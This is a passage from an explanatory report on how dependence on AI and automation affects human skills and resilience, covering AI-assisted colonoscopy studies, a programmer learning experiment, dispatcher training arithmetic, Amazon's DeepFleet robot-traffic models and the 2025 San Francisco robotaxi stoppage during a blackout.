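The same doctors worked in both periods, but their workload and patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether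 a patient was over 60. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

The examinations that did use AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% when the same doctors worked without AI a few months earlier, though the difference could be chance. If the software helps at all, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors got worse whether or not the AI was on, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors may not have lost any skill. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which favours the first explanation, because one would expect this if the doctors were missing small growths rather than seeing healthier patients.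 But there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

In a 2025 letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues warned against treating the finding as a reason to retreat from AI. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

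One such trial was already under way in Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study, so the two results do not come from opposing groups of researchers. The trial measured the share of patients found to have a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which needs no laboratory test. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The researchers found no significant loss, although the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%.

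The timing of the measurements could explain why the studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI has gone. If they are right, that is reassuring about an outage that lasts for months, but much less so about the first hour, when a control room needs its people most. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, so they may have paid it little attention.

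A third study, from Japan, also found no decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Ordinary learning could therefore mask a small loss. Reviews may give readers a more pessimistic picture than these studies justify. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on the question only in the Polish study.

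Airline pilots are a closer comparison to control-room staff, since autopilots have done most of their flying for decades. The Polish researchers, in the same reply, cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. Stephen Casner and three colleagues got more mixed results in an experiment published in 2014, in which 16 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747 with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The experiment was small and had no record of how well each pilot had flown years earlier, so it can't show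 how much skill anyone had lost. It does suggest that manual skills may last longer than the thinking skills, which would be bad news for dispatchers, because their work is nearly all diagnosis and planning.

None of this evidence is about people who run a grid, a chemical plant or a warehouse. Endoscopists use their skill daily, but a dispatcher may go an entire career without restarting a dead network, with or without automation. Dispatchers have always had to learn that skill through drills, so AI does not deprive them of practice on the job. They could, however, lose the everyday familiarity with the network that helps them in an emergency, and colonoscopy is a reasonable, if distant, comparison for that loss.

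### Skills that nobody learns in the first place

The best experiment relevant to people who start work after the automation arrives is on programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. They all then took a quiz without AI on understanding Trio's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors in such code.

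The programmers who used AI learned less, averaging 50% on the quiz compared with 67% for those who worked without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than to 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

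Shen and Tamkin think much of the gap comes from how many errors each group ran into. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Fixing some of those errors requires working out how Trio behaves, which the quiz tested. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs to supervise AI-written code.

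How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Four participants had it write all the code and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their work and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, sorted out their own errors and averaged 65%. Two let it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so perhaps the keener learners asked better questions. The random assignment supports the overall gap between the two halves, but not advice about the best way to use an assistant.

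No participant knew Trio to begin with, so the experiment measures skill that people never acquired rather than skill they lost, although the paper uses the word "erosion" in one place. The experiment was also short, with a quiz straight after the tasks, and nobody's job depended on learning the material. The assistant could only chat, and ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that do whole tasks unaided to leave people with even less skill, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

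In the study's early trial runs, roughly a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and watch screen recordings. A company that tells its trainees to practise without AI may well have the same trouble.

The Norwegian trial is somewhat reassuring about beginners. Its seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did far more of the last phase's examinations than others, the first and last figures were about equal. But about 17 months passed between those two phases, and one might expect a beginner to improve in that time. The flat result could therefore mean that AI did no harm or that it cancelled out some ordinary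 learning. To tell these apart, the trial would have needed a group of beginners who never used AI. Some of the doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI raises people's performance while they use it but leaves their later unaided ability flat or lower, depending heavily on how they use it. The paper also explains that nobody knows how widespread the effect is, because AI companies' records of millions of conversations don't show whether users learned anything. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups over short periods.

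### Skilled people who accept a wrong answer

Measuring automation bias requires leaving the AI on, letting it make mistakes, and counting how often people go along with them. The Polish study and the programming experiment both tested people with the AI switched off, so neither measures it. The evidence from colonoscopy is indirect. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking it, and the doctors more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching for themselves. Budzyń and colleagues cite a similar experiment with breast X-rays, in which people detected less when they expected support from AI.

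More practice does not necessarily solve this problem. Bainbridge argued that if a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more information, the person cannot check the decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". A Shenzhen dispatcher with thirty years' experience faces a milder version of it when reading an order drafted by the utility's model. The order is short enough to check line by line, but after a thousand correct orders it is tempting to skim.

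Organizations might plant deliberate mistakes to keep people alert, as airport security services do with fake weapons in luggage scans. Bainbridge thought it would be wrong to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planting errors in a separate exercise would avoid that, though people may check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise. Bainbridge also suggested that the computer could make its decisions by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even when a faster method exists. A utility that buys AI to cut a half-hour task to seconds is unlikely to want this.

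### When losing a skill does no harm

Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term *skill reallocation*, and compare it to long division, which many people can no longer do, without disastrous results. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give their attention to something else. An endoscopist who spends less effort scanning each frame might inspect the folds of the bowel that a camera easily misses. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

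That condition is the important one, and calculators meet it because a broken one is easy to replace and they do not all fail at once. Shen and Tamkin made a similar judgement when they left questions on writing code from memory out of their quiz, because people can quickly correct such mistakes with a web search.

Even taken at face value, the Polish result would not show that patients are worse off. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for US veterans. Detection rose by four percentage points at the sites that adopted AI. If doctors gained those four points whenever the AI was on and lost the Polish six whenever it was off, the software would have to be off for two in every five examinations before the losses cancelled the gains. This estimate is rough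 because the two studies are so different, but a hospital whose software works 99% of the time would clearly have a higher detection rate overall.

Weighing average gains against losses in this way is misleading for a power grid. A missed adenoma on a day without AI harms one patient, and the next day's detections offset it in the average. If a control room cannot restore power on the one night when its software is down, many homes lose heat at once, and years of smoother dispatching do not reduce that harm. People also get the least practice at handling rare failures. Even strong evidence that AI improves average results therefore does little to show whether a city could cope without it.

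### Keeping a skill alive in a simulator

Bainbridge's preferred remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. She expected some managers to find this laughable, and offered simulators as the alternative. A crude simulator can teach operators how a process basically behaves, but they need a realistic one, which costs more, to learn fast, accurate reactions. If they have to spot a fault from the way readings change over time, the simulator has to reproduce those changes rather than just show a picture of the control panel.

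Operators can't use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Trainers can prepare them for surprises only by teaching general strategies, such as how to narrow down a cause with the information available. Bainbridge also found it odd that operators are usually drilled in following written procedures and then expected to use their intelligence when the procedures don't cover a problem.

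For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues propose "AI-off practice", periods of routine work or simulation with the software disabled. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. AI-off practice is easy to recommend for colonoscopy, where a doctor sees many similar patients and an unassisted examination is still standard care. A grid company cannot as readily let out-of-practice dispatchers run its live network without AI, so it would have to do most of this practice in a simulator. The case for simulators is sensible but rests mainly on reasoning, so each company would have to measure how much of a lapsed skill a course restores and how long the improvement lasts.

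### What an organisation can remember

A company can retain a skill even when individual employees lose it. It needs enough capable people in the right places, which is easier than keeping everyone in practice.

In an invented example, a control room employs 20 dispatchers in five shifts of four. All of them learned to restore the network by hand before the company automated the work. The two longest-serving dispatchers retire each year, and their two replacements learn only the automated system. Restoring the network by hand takes two people on every shift who can do it, so the company needs ten.

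Suppose first that the skill never fades. The number of capable dispatchers falls by two a year, from 20 to ten after five years, and until then a manager can still cover every shift by spreading them evenly. In the sixth year there are eight, and one shift has no pair. After ten years there are none, and the company has lost the ability entirely even though no dispatcher has forgotten anything.

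Now suppose that the skill lasts only two years without practice. By the end of the second year nobody can do the job, even though 16 of the 20 original dispatchers still work there. Only a drill would reveal the problem, because the staff list would still look strong.

Training changes both outcomes. If a three-day simulator course keeps one person capable for two years, the company can keep ten people capable by training five of them a year. That takes 15 of the roughly 4,400 days the dispatchers work between them each year, or about a third of 1%. Even ten-day courses would take little more than 1% of their time. If the company trained only four people a year, it would have eight capable people and an uncovered shift.

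On these assumptions, the training budget matters far more than the retirement rate, and a company can prevent the loss of skill quite cheaply. But training has no visible benefit in a year without a failure, so its budget is easy to cut. The instructors also retire. After ten years, nobody in this control room has ever restored the real network by hand, and the course can be no better than the simulator and the notes the veterans left.

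Written manuals slow this decline but don't stop it, because procedures cannot cover every case, as Bainbridge observed, and operators have to fill the gaps from their own understanding. A paper copy is useful because operators may need the manual when the computers are down. Teams help more, because one person who knows the network can direct three who only know how to follow a switching order. Ukrainian crews could switch substations by hand after the 2015 cyberattack partly because they were still used to working that way.

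A company that has lost a skill can still hire people who have it from a utility that automated later, or bring in a retired dispatcher for a month. This works as long as someone still does the job by hand. If every utility automates in the same decade and cuts the same training, they will all run out of people to hire at about the same time.

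## How Amazon coordinates a million warehouse robots

Training people to work by hand helps only in buildings where manual work is possible. Retailers now design some large warehouses around robots, and Amazon operates more of these robots than any other organisation. Its network is the closest thing today to a globally coordinated robot workforce.

Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, at a warehouse in Japan, and that its robots worked at more than 300 sites. In October 2026, Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* still gave the total as more than a million, alongside more than 1.5 million employees. The number in service may be lower. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* describes the million as robots that Amazon has developed, produced and deployed, which could include retired ones. *DEEPFLEET*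 (2025), a technical paper from Amazon's robotics division, puts the number deployed in the company's warehouses at "hundreds of thousands".

When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it also introduced DeepFleet, a set of AI models trained on the robots' movements. Amazon said DeepFleet would coordinate robots across its network and cut their travel time by 10%, but the models in the paper only forecast how robots on a single warehouse floor will move over the next minute.

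### Bringing shelves to workers

In a conventional warehouse, workers spend 70% of their time searching for items and walking, according to *Collision avoidance and path finding in a robotic mobile fulfillment system* (2025). Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, removed most of the walking by putting goods on movable shelves. A low, wheeled robot drives under a shelf, lifts it and carries it to a worker at the edge of the floor. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) reported that the system at least doubled productivity and that a large site might need 500 robots or more. By the time Amazon's fleet passed half a million robots, a typical Amazon warehouse had four floors and at least 4,000 robots, according to Amazon Science's *Watch Amazon's mobile robots in action*. On sorting floors, other robots carry single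 packages and drop them down the chute for their destination.

When a customer orders a toothbrush, several shelves may hold one. The software has to choose a shelf, a robot to fetch it and a worker to receive it, while thousands of other orders need the same robots. These choices, called task assignment, have to suit the workers as well as the robots. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) describes how Amazon redesigned its picking software to suit both.

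Each robot then needs a route that avoids all the others. If every robot has five options at each step, ten robots have almost ten million combinations of moves for a single step (5¹⁰ = 9,765,625). No program can compare every combination for thousands of robots, and MIT News reports that even the best path-finding algorithms have difficulty finding routes fast enough when a warehouse has 800.

Conventional planning software therefore simplifies the problem. In *prioritised planning*, the program plans one robot at a time and books each cell of the floor for the seconds that robot will occupy it. If a crossing is booked for the first robot at second 12, the next one must wait or go round. This is fast, but robots planned early can force long detours on those planned later. *Conflict-based search* starts by planning every robot's route as if it were alone. When two routes collide, the program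 makes two copies of the plan and bars a different one of the two robots from the disputed cell in each. It then continues with whichever copy requires less total travel time. The results are better, but the copies can multiply until the program runs out of time. *DEEPFLEET* lists both methods among the most successful, but notes that such methods often struggle with large numbers of robots when physical limits on their movement are included.

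Researchers at the University of Southern California and Amazon Robotics found another way to reduce planning work. Warehouse robots keep getting new destinations, so planning a robot's entire route without collisions is often wasted work, according to Supply Chain Dive. VentureBeat reports that the researchers' method produced good plans for up to 1,000 simulated robots with constantly changing goals.

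Even a plan without collisions can be slow. Suppose 40 robots arrive together at a crossing that lets one through every two seconds. The last one waits 78 seconds, so a detour that adds 20 seconds would be quicker for most of them. Adding robots moves more goods only until they start to obstruct one another. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* says that Amazon's route planner at the time dealt with each robot separately and ignored interactions between them. A forecast of where queues will form could help such a planner avoid them.

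### Four models of a warehouse floor

Amazon trains a model to predict what its warehouse robots will do, even though its engineers wrote the rules the robots follow. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* gives two reasons. Simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing, and improving the fleet's plans already uses all the available computing time. A trained model can estimate the outcome quickly. Amazon also hopes that a model that has learned to predict traffic can then learn other tasks, as chatbots did after learning to predict the next word.

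*DEEPFLEET* represents a warehouse floor as a map of cells joined by permitted moves. Each robot has a position, a heading and a destination, and is either carrying something or empty. It can go forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The researchers trained four model designs on records from working warehouses.

The *robot-centric* model predicts the next action of one robot at a time. Its input covers that robot's last five states and actions, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest cells and the 100 nearest objects, such as shelves and charging stations.

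The *robot-floor* model also predicts each robot's next action, but uses the robot's last ten states and actions plus a snapshot of the entire floor. The prediction for any robot can therefore depend on conditions at the far end of the building.

The *image-floor* model treats the floor as a picture in which each cell is a pixel. It uses 60 seconds of earlier pictures to predict the next one, including how far each robot has moved, which way it faces and whether it has a load.

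The *graph-floor* model keeps the map of cells and permitted moves, and takes four seconds of activity on the whole floor as input. In each round of calculation, it updates every cell's description with information from neighbouring cells, so the effect of a blocked aisle can spread outwards. The model predicts every robot's next action and next state.

### One robot, one step

Suppose a robot carrying a shelf east to a workstation is one cell short of a crossing, and another robot is approaching the crossing from the north. The robot-centric model first describes the surroundings relative to the loaded robot, so that similar crossings look alike in any warehouse and from any direction. It condenses this description into a list of numbers, combines it with the lists from the robot's previous steps, and assigns a probability to each possible action. In this invented example, it assigns 70%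 to moving forward, 25% to waiting and 5% to all other actions.

The loaded robot's most likely action is to move forward. A separate program with fixed rules checks whether the move is possible by going through the robots in turn and reserving the cells each one needs. If the robot from the north has already reserved the crossing, the loaded robot waits. The program then updates the robots' positions, which become the input to the next prediction. The same calculation runs for every robot at once, and repeating it produces a forecast for the next minute.

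During training, the model receives a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to what the real robot did:

penalty = −ln(probability of the robot's actual action)

If the robot moved forward, the penalty is about 0.36. If it did something the model had given only a 5% chance, the penalty is about 3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over millions of hours of robot movement.

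The model therefore learns to imitate how Amazon's existing software moves the robots, including its bad decisions. If the planner sends too many robots through one crossing, a perfect model will predict the resulting queue, but another program or further training has to turn that prediction into a better route. New routes also change the traffic, so a model trained on the old ones may become less accurate as soon as the planner starts using its predictions.

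### How well the forecasts did

The researchers tested the models on seven days of records from seven floors that they had left out of the training data. Each model started from a real situation and forecast the next 60 seconds.

*Position error* is the average distance in metres between a robot's predicted and actual paths, after a calculation has stretched or squeezed time to line them up. A robot on the right route but slightly late scores well. The same method gives separate errors for the robot's state and for the timing of loading and unloading. *Congestion error* compares predicted delay with actual delay, where delay is a share of travel time:

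delay = (actual travel time − travel time with no robots in the way) ÷ actual travel time

If a journey takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20%. A congestion error of 3.4% means the model might have predicted a delay of 20.7% instead.

| Design | Parameters (numbers set in training) | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (m) | State error | Timing error | Congestion error |
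|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.68 | 0.11 | 14.91 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 700,000 | 16.11 | 0.23 | 6.53 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.02 | 1.58 | 48.29 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.75 | 0.75 | 21.35 | 14.22% |

The robot-centric model did best on everything except timing. The image-floor model failed badly, and some of its forecasts had robots leaping across the floor from one second to the next. The researchers suspect that image-processing methods suit large shapes better than interactions between single pixels.

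The researchers judged the robot-centric and graph-floor designs the most promising, which they explain mainly by the fact that traffic is mostly local. What a robot does next depends chiefly on the robots and obstacles nearby, and distant events affect it through a chain of neighbours. A model that processes the whole floor for every robot uses much of its capacity on information that hardly matters.

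The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The researchers sized the models to fit the hardware they had, which they admit makes direct comparison difficult. The robot-centric model also had about seven times as much training data as the robot-floor model. The graph-floor model did worse than the robot-floor model on every measure except position, and its appeal is that it came fairly close with about one sixty-fifth of the parameters. The paper also says both favoured designs update each robot when it acts instead of at fixed intervals, but elsewhere it describes the graph-floor model's updates as synchronous.

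The researchers trained larger versions of the two favoured designs, and both improved with more data. For the graph-floor model they could estimate the best size for a given amount of computing. A model that is too small cannot represent the traffic, while one that is too large uses up the computing budget before it has processed enough data. The best size rose with the budget along a regular curve, which the researchers extended to a model of about a billion parameters, some 80 times larger than the one in the table. Training it would take 6.6 million recorded episodes of floor activity and a few weeks on a small cluster of computers. Drawing such a curve for the robot-centric model would require longer training runs. The researchers measured improvement in both designs by the training penalty, so the curves do not show how much better a larger model would forecast congestion.

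### Where the 10% comes from

*DEEPFLEET* does not test travel time or compare a warehouse that uses the models with one that doesn't. It describes congestion forecasting, routing and rescheduling as applications the models are meant to support.

The 10% figure comes from Amazon's publicity. The mid-2025 announcement said that DeepFleet "will improve" travel efficiency by 10%, which Digital Commerce 360 (2025) called an estimate. The later Amazon Science article says that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, and that it raises efficiency by 10%. But the article ends by saying that Amazon is still developing the models, first to predict congestion and, in the longer term, to assign tasks. In October 2026, Infobae reported Amazon's claim that DeepFleet had reduced travel time by 10%.

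The forecast gain was thus later described as an achievement, although no measurement had been published. The gain may well be real, since Amazon can measure its own robots' journeys precisely, but these accounts all omit the warehouses, the period and the software used for comparison. Amazon could settle whether the gain is real by using DeepFleet on alternate weeks at several sites and comparing journey times on days with similar numbers of orders.

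The accounts also leave it unclear how much DeepFleet decides. On the most cautious reading, it predicts queues for a conventional planner, which still chooses the routes. If so, switching the model off would return the fleet to its earlier performance, and a journey cut from 100 seconds to 90 would take 100 again. The slowdown would be inconvenient, but Amazon would hardly depend on the model.

Dependence could still grow. Better forecasts might let a manager put 4,600 robots on floors where 4,000 used to be the limit. If the forecasts then became unavailable, the old planner would have more traffic than it could handle, and performance might fall well below where it started. Amazon's longer-term plan to have models assign the tasks would add to the problem if engineers stopped maintaining the old assignment software.

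### One model, many separate floors

*DEEPFLEET* mentions a "centralized coordinator" that issues tasks on a single warehouse floor. Robots in different warehouses cannot collide, so avoiding collisions gives Amazon no reason to control them all from one place. The paper's forecasts are also limited to a single building.

Local traffic control is therefore more likely, though not certain. In an account of its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, Amazon says that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, stores and processes data from the robots' sensors, cameras and machinery, but it doesn't specify which of those functions the robots need from minute to minute. If the planner runs on computers inside the building, the robots could keep working through a cloud failure like the one in October 2025, at least until they ran out of orders to fill, but they could not if it runs in a distant data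 centre.

The DeepFleet models are a clearer common dependency. Amazon trains them on data from warehouses around the world and intends to use them throughout its network, so warehouses would share them even if each one controls its own robots. A faulty update could slow hundreds of sites on the same day. Amazon could limit the damage by updating a few sites first and keeping the previous version ready.

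Some newer robots need less central direction. Proteus, which moves carts, finds its own way around people and obstacles. FreightWaves reports that Amazon is testing a version that accepts conversational instructions and works out its own priorities, route and timing, and that the company expects to use it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Such a robot might keep working when a central planner stops, if it doesn't need a distant computer to interpret its instructions.

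### Who understands the robots

Engineers can inspect the conventional planner much as they would any other program. If a robot stood still for a minute, they can look up which reservation blocked it and why. Swati Singhal, a software engineer at Amazon, also describes full-scale 3D simulations of planned warehouses, which use the software that decides how the robots move and reveal bottlenecks before opening day. Designers can wait hours for an answer, so simulation works for them even though Amazon considers it too slow for a live fleet.

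DeepFleet is as opaque as the water company's model, though engineers can measure its errors, or add an imaginary robot to the input and see how the forecast changes. Amazon has advertised for a postdoctoral scientist to develop ways of interpreting the models, which suggests that its researchers don't think the problem is solved. The opacity does little harm in a traffic forecast, since anyone can compare the forecast with what happened a minute later. It would matter more if a model assigned the work, because nobody could see how the day would have gone under a different assignment.

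The people running each site are also starting to get advice from AI. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presents Project Eluna as an AI system that helps operators make decisions. If it works well, automation bias may become a risk for them too. At the same time, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system for coordinating several robotic arms, but it stopped using it within months, by February 2026. A planner that every warehouse has used for years would be much harder to withdraw than a new system like Blue Jay.

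Warehouse floor staff deal with ordinary failures all the time. At Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, they monitor the robots, clear stoppages and sort out damaged or mislabelled goods, according to Realtid's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*. They also still load the lorries. The site employs more than 3,000 people, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023, and Amazon attributes the growth to demand. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon Robots Keep Getting Smarter* describes "amnesty technicians" who work alongside more than 3,000 mobile robots in Kent, Washington. Automation has also increased the need for one kind of expertise, since Amazon says Shreveport needs 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering.

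These people know how to get robots moving again, usually one or a few at a time. If a whole fleet of 4,000 robots stopped and each needed ten minutes of a technician's attention, twenty technicians would need more than 33 hours to restart them. If one command could restart them all, recovery might take only a few minutes. Recovery time therefore depends heavily on whether the fault is in the central software or in the robots. A stopped warehouse robot blocks only an aisle, which is less disruptive than a robotaxi stopped on a public road, where it can block traffic.

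### Running the building by hand

The manager at Tracy told reporters that Robin, a robotic arm that sorts packages, does the work of two to seven people. With enough extra workers, a warehouse could probably sort packages by hand again, because the task is simple and people did it recently. Fetching goods by hand from a robotic storage floor is much harder.

If picking takes up the 30% of a worker's time not spent searching and walking, a worker who no longer had to do either could handle up to 3.3 times as many items. Wurman and colleagues found that productivity at least doubled, which is within that limit. Going back to searching and walking would take two or three times as many pickers for the same output, even in a building that suited them.

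A warehouse designed for robots doesn't suit human workers. Supply Chain Dive reports that Amazon has credited its robots with raising storage capacity by 40%, and part of that gain presumably comes from packing shelves together without leaving aisles for people. A worker who needs a shelf in the middle of a block would have to move the shelves in front of it. Amazon's Hercules robots lift up to 1,250 pounds (567 kilograms), so a full shelf may weigh far more than one person can move. Companies could keep hand-operated equipment for moving shelves, but they would need a lot of it to make a difference.

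Workers would also need to know where everything is. Robots rearrange the shelves all day, so an experienced employee cannot learn the layout the way a shopkeeper does. If the robots fail but the stock records survive, a worker can look up the right shelf. If the records are lost too, finding a toothbrush stocked on only one of 5,000 shelves would take one person about 83 hours on average, at two minutes per shelf. An up-to-date copy of the stock records that staff can read without the main system may be more useful than any amount of practice at manual picking.

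This fallback to manual work can fail even if nobody at Amazon has forgotten anything, because the building and its records make manual work impractical. Picking an item off a shelf can be taught in a morning, so deskilling is a smaller problem here than in a control room.

If a warehouse fails, Amazon's practical fallback is to send its orders to another. Suppose Amazon had 300 identical sites, each stocking the same goods and running at 90% of capacity. Any 270 could do all the work, so it could lose 30 without delaying a parcel. If better coordination encouraged it to close some sites and run the rest at 97%, it could lose only nine of every 300. Sending orders elsewhere would not help in either case if the fault were in software that all the sites share.

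A failure on that scale would be a disaster for Amazon and a serious problem for customers who get medicines or other essentials from it. Most people could still go to a shop, as long as the shops' suppliers did not use the same software.

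## Robotaxi fleets that stopped at once in San Francisco and Wuhan

Robotaxis, which drive themselves with nobody at the wheel, have twice stopped in large numbers on a single evening. On 20 December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, cars run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, waited at darkened junctions and blocked traffic. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. People in both cities still knew how to drive, but the cars had no drivers on board to move them.

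### What the car does and when it asks for help

Each car's onboard software uses sensor data to steer, brake and determine when to cross a junction, without waiting for instructions. The company's servers match riders with cars, call cars back to a depot and deliver software updates. In an ambiguous situation, the onboard software can request advice from a remote assistant.

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, replied that a lorry must stay safe even if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its assistants work from a common pool and don't watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, the system passes it to a free assistant with the right training, who returns to the pool after answering. Requests range from checking whether a car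 is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo says that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software can reject them and settles most questions before anyone replies.

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (*Advice, not control*, 2026). Half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The 70 included the specialists who deal with collisions and emergency crews. Waymo does not appear to have published how many people were working on the night of the blackout.

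Waymo's assistants can advise a stuck car but cannot drive it away, so if the car still will not move, somebody has to go to it. The company has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to get it off a fast road, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

Human advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a human assistant. Waymo's software can reject bad advice, but in that case it didn't. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars rely on it.

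### The evening the signals went dark

The San Francisco blackout began with a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. The fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic signals started going dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but in some cases the software first asks an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked well enough in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

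Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first few hours of the outage. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed. Cars waited for confirmation, as Waymo had designed them to, some of them at junctions. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

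Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, put the start of the problems earlier. She told a public hearing in March 2026 that they began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the AI Incident Database, Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the road.

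The delays left at least three Waymo cars in the way of emergency services, according to the hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed answers on the hotline. Cars and hotline callers probably competed for some of the same staff, since the specialists who deal with emergency crews belong to the remote assistance team. If so, the surge that left cars blocking roads also made it harder for the city to report them.

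The most often quoted figure from that day is 1,593, the number of times a Waymo car stopped for two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and could not proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area during those hours, and some stopped more than once, so SFCTA's description of the figure as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" is wrong.

Waymo also points out that some cars stopped away from dark signals, stuck in jams or behind other stationary vehicles, and that without an expert review it can't be certain every car needed the help it received. These are fair objections to using the figure as a measure of blocked junctions. But the figure may also understate the harm, because a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count as one. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

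### When a pool of assistants runs out

Like the water company's three repair crews, a pool of assistants is enough as long as cars need help at different times. During the blackout, more than a quarter of Waymo's fleet spent some time in an area where every car might request the same help.

The most requests that a pool can answer is simple to calculate:

requests answered per minute = assistants available ÷ minutes spent on each request

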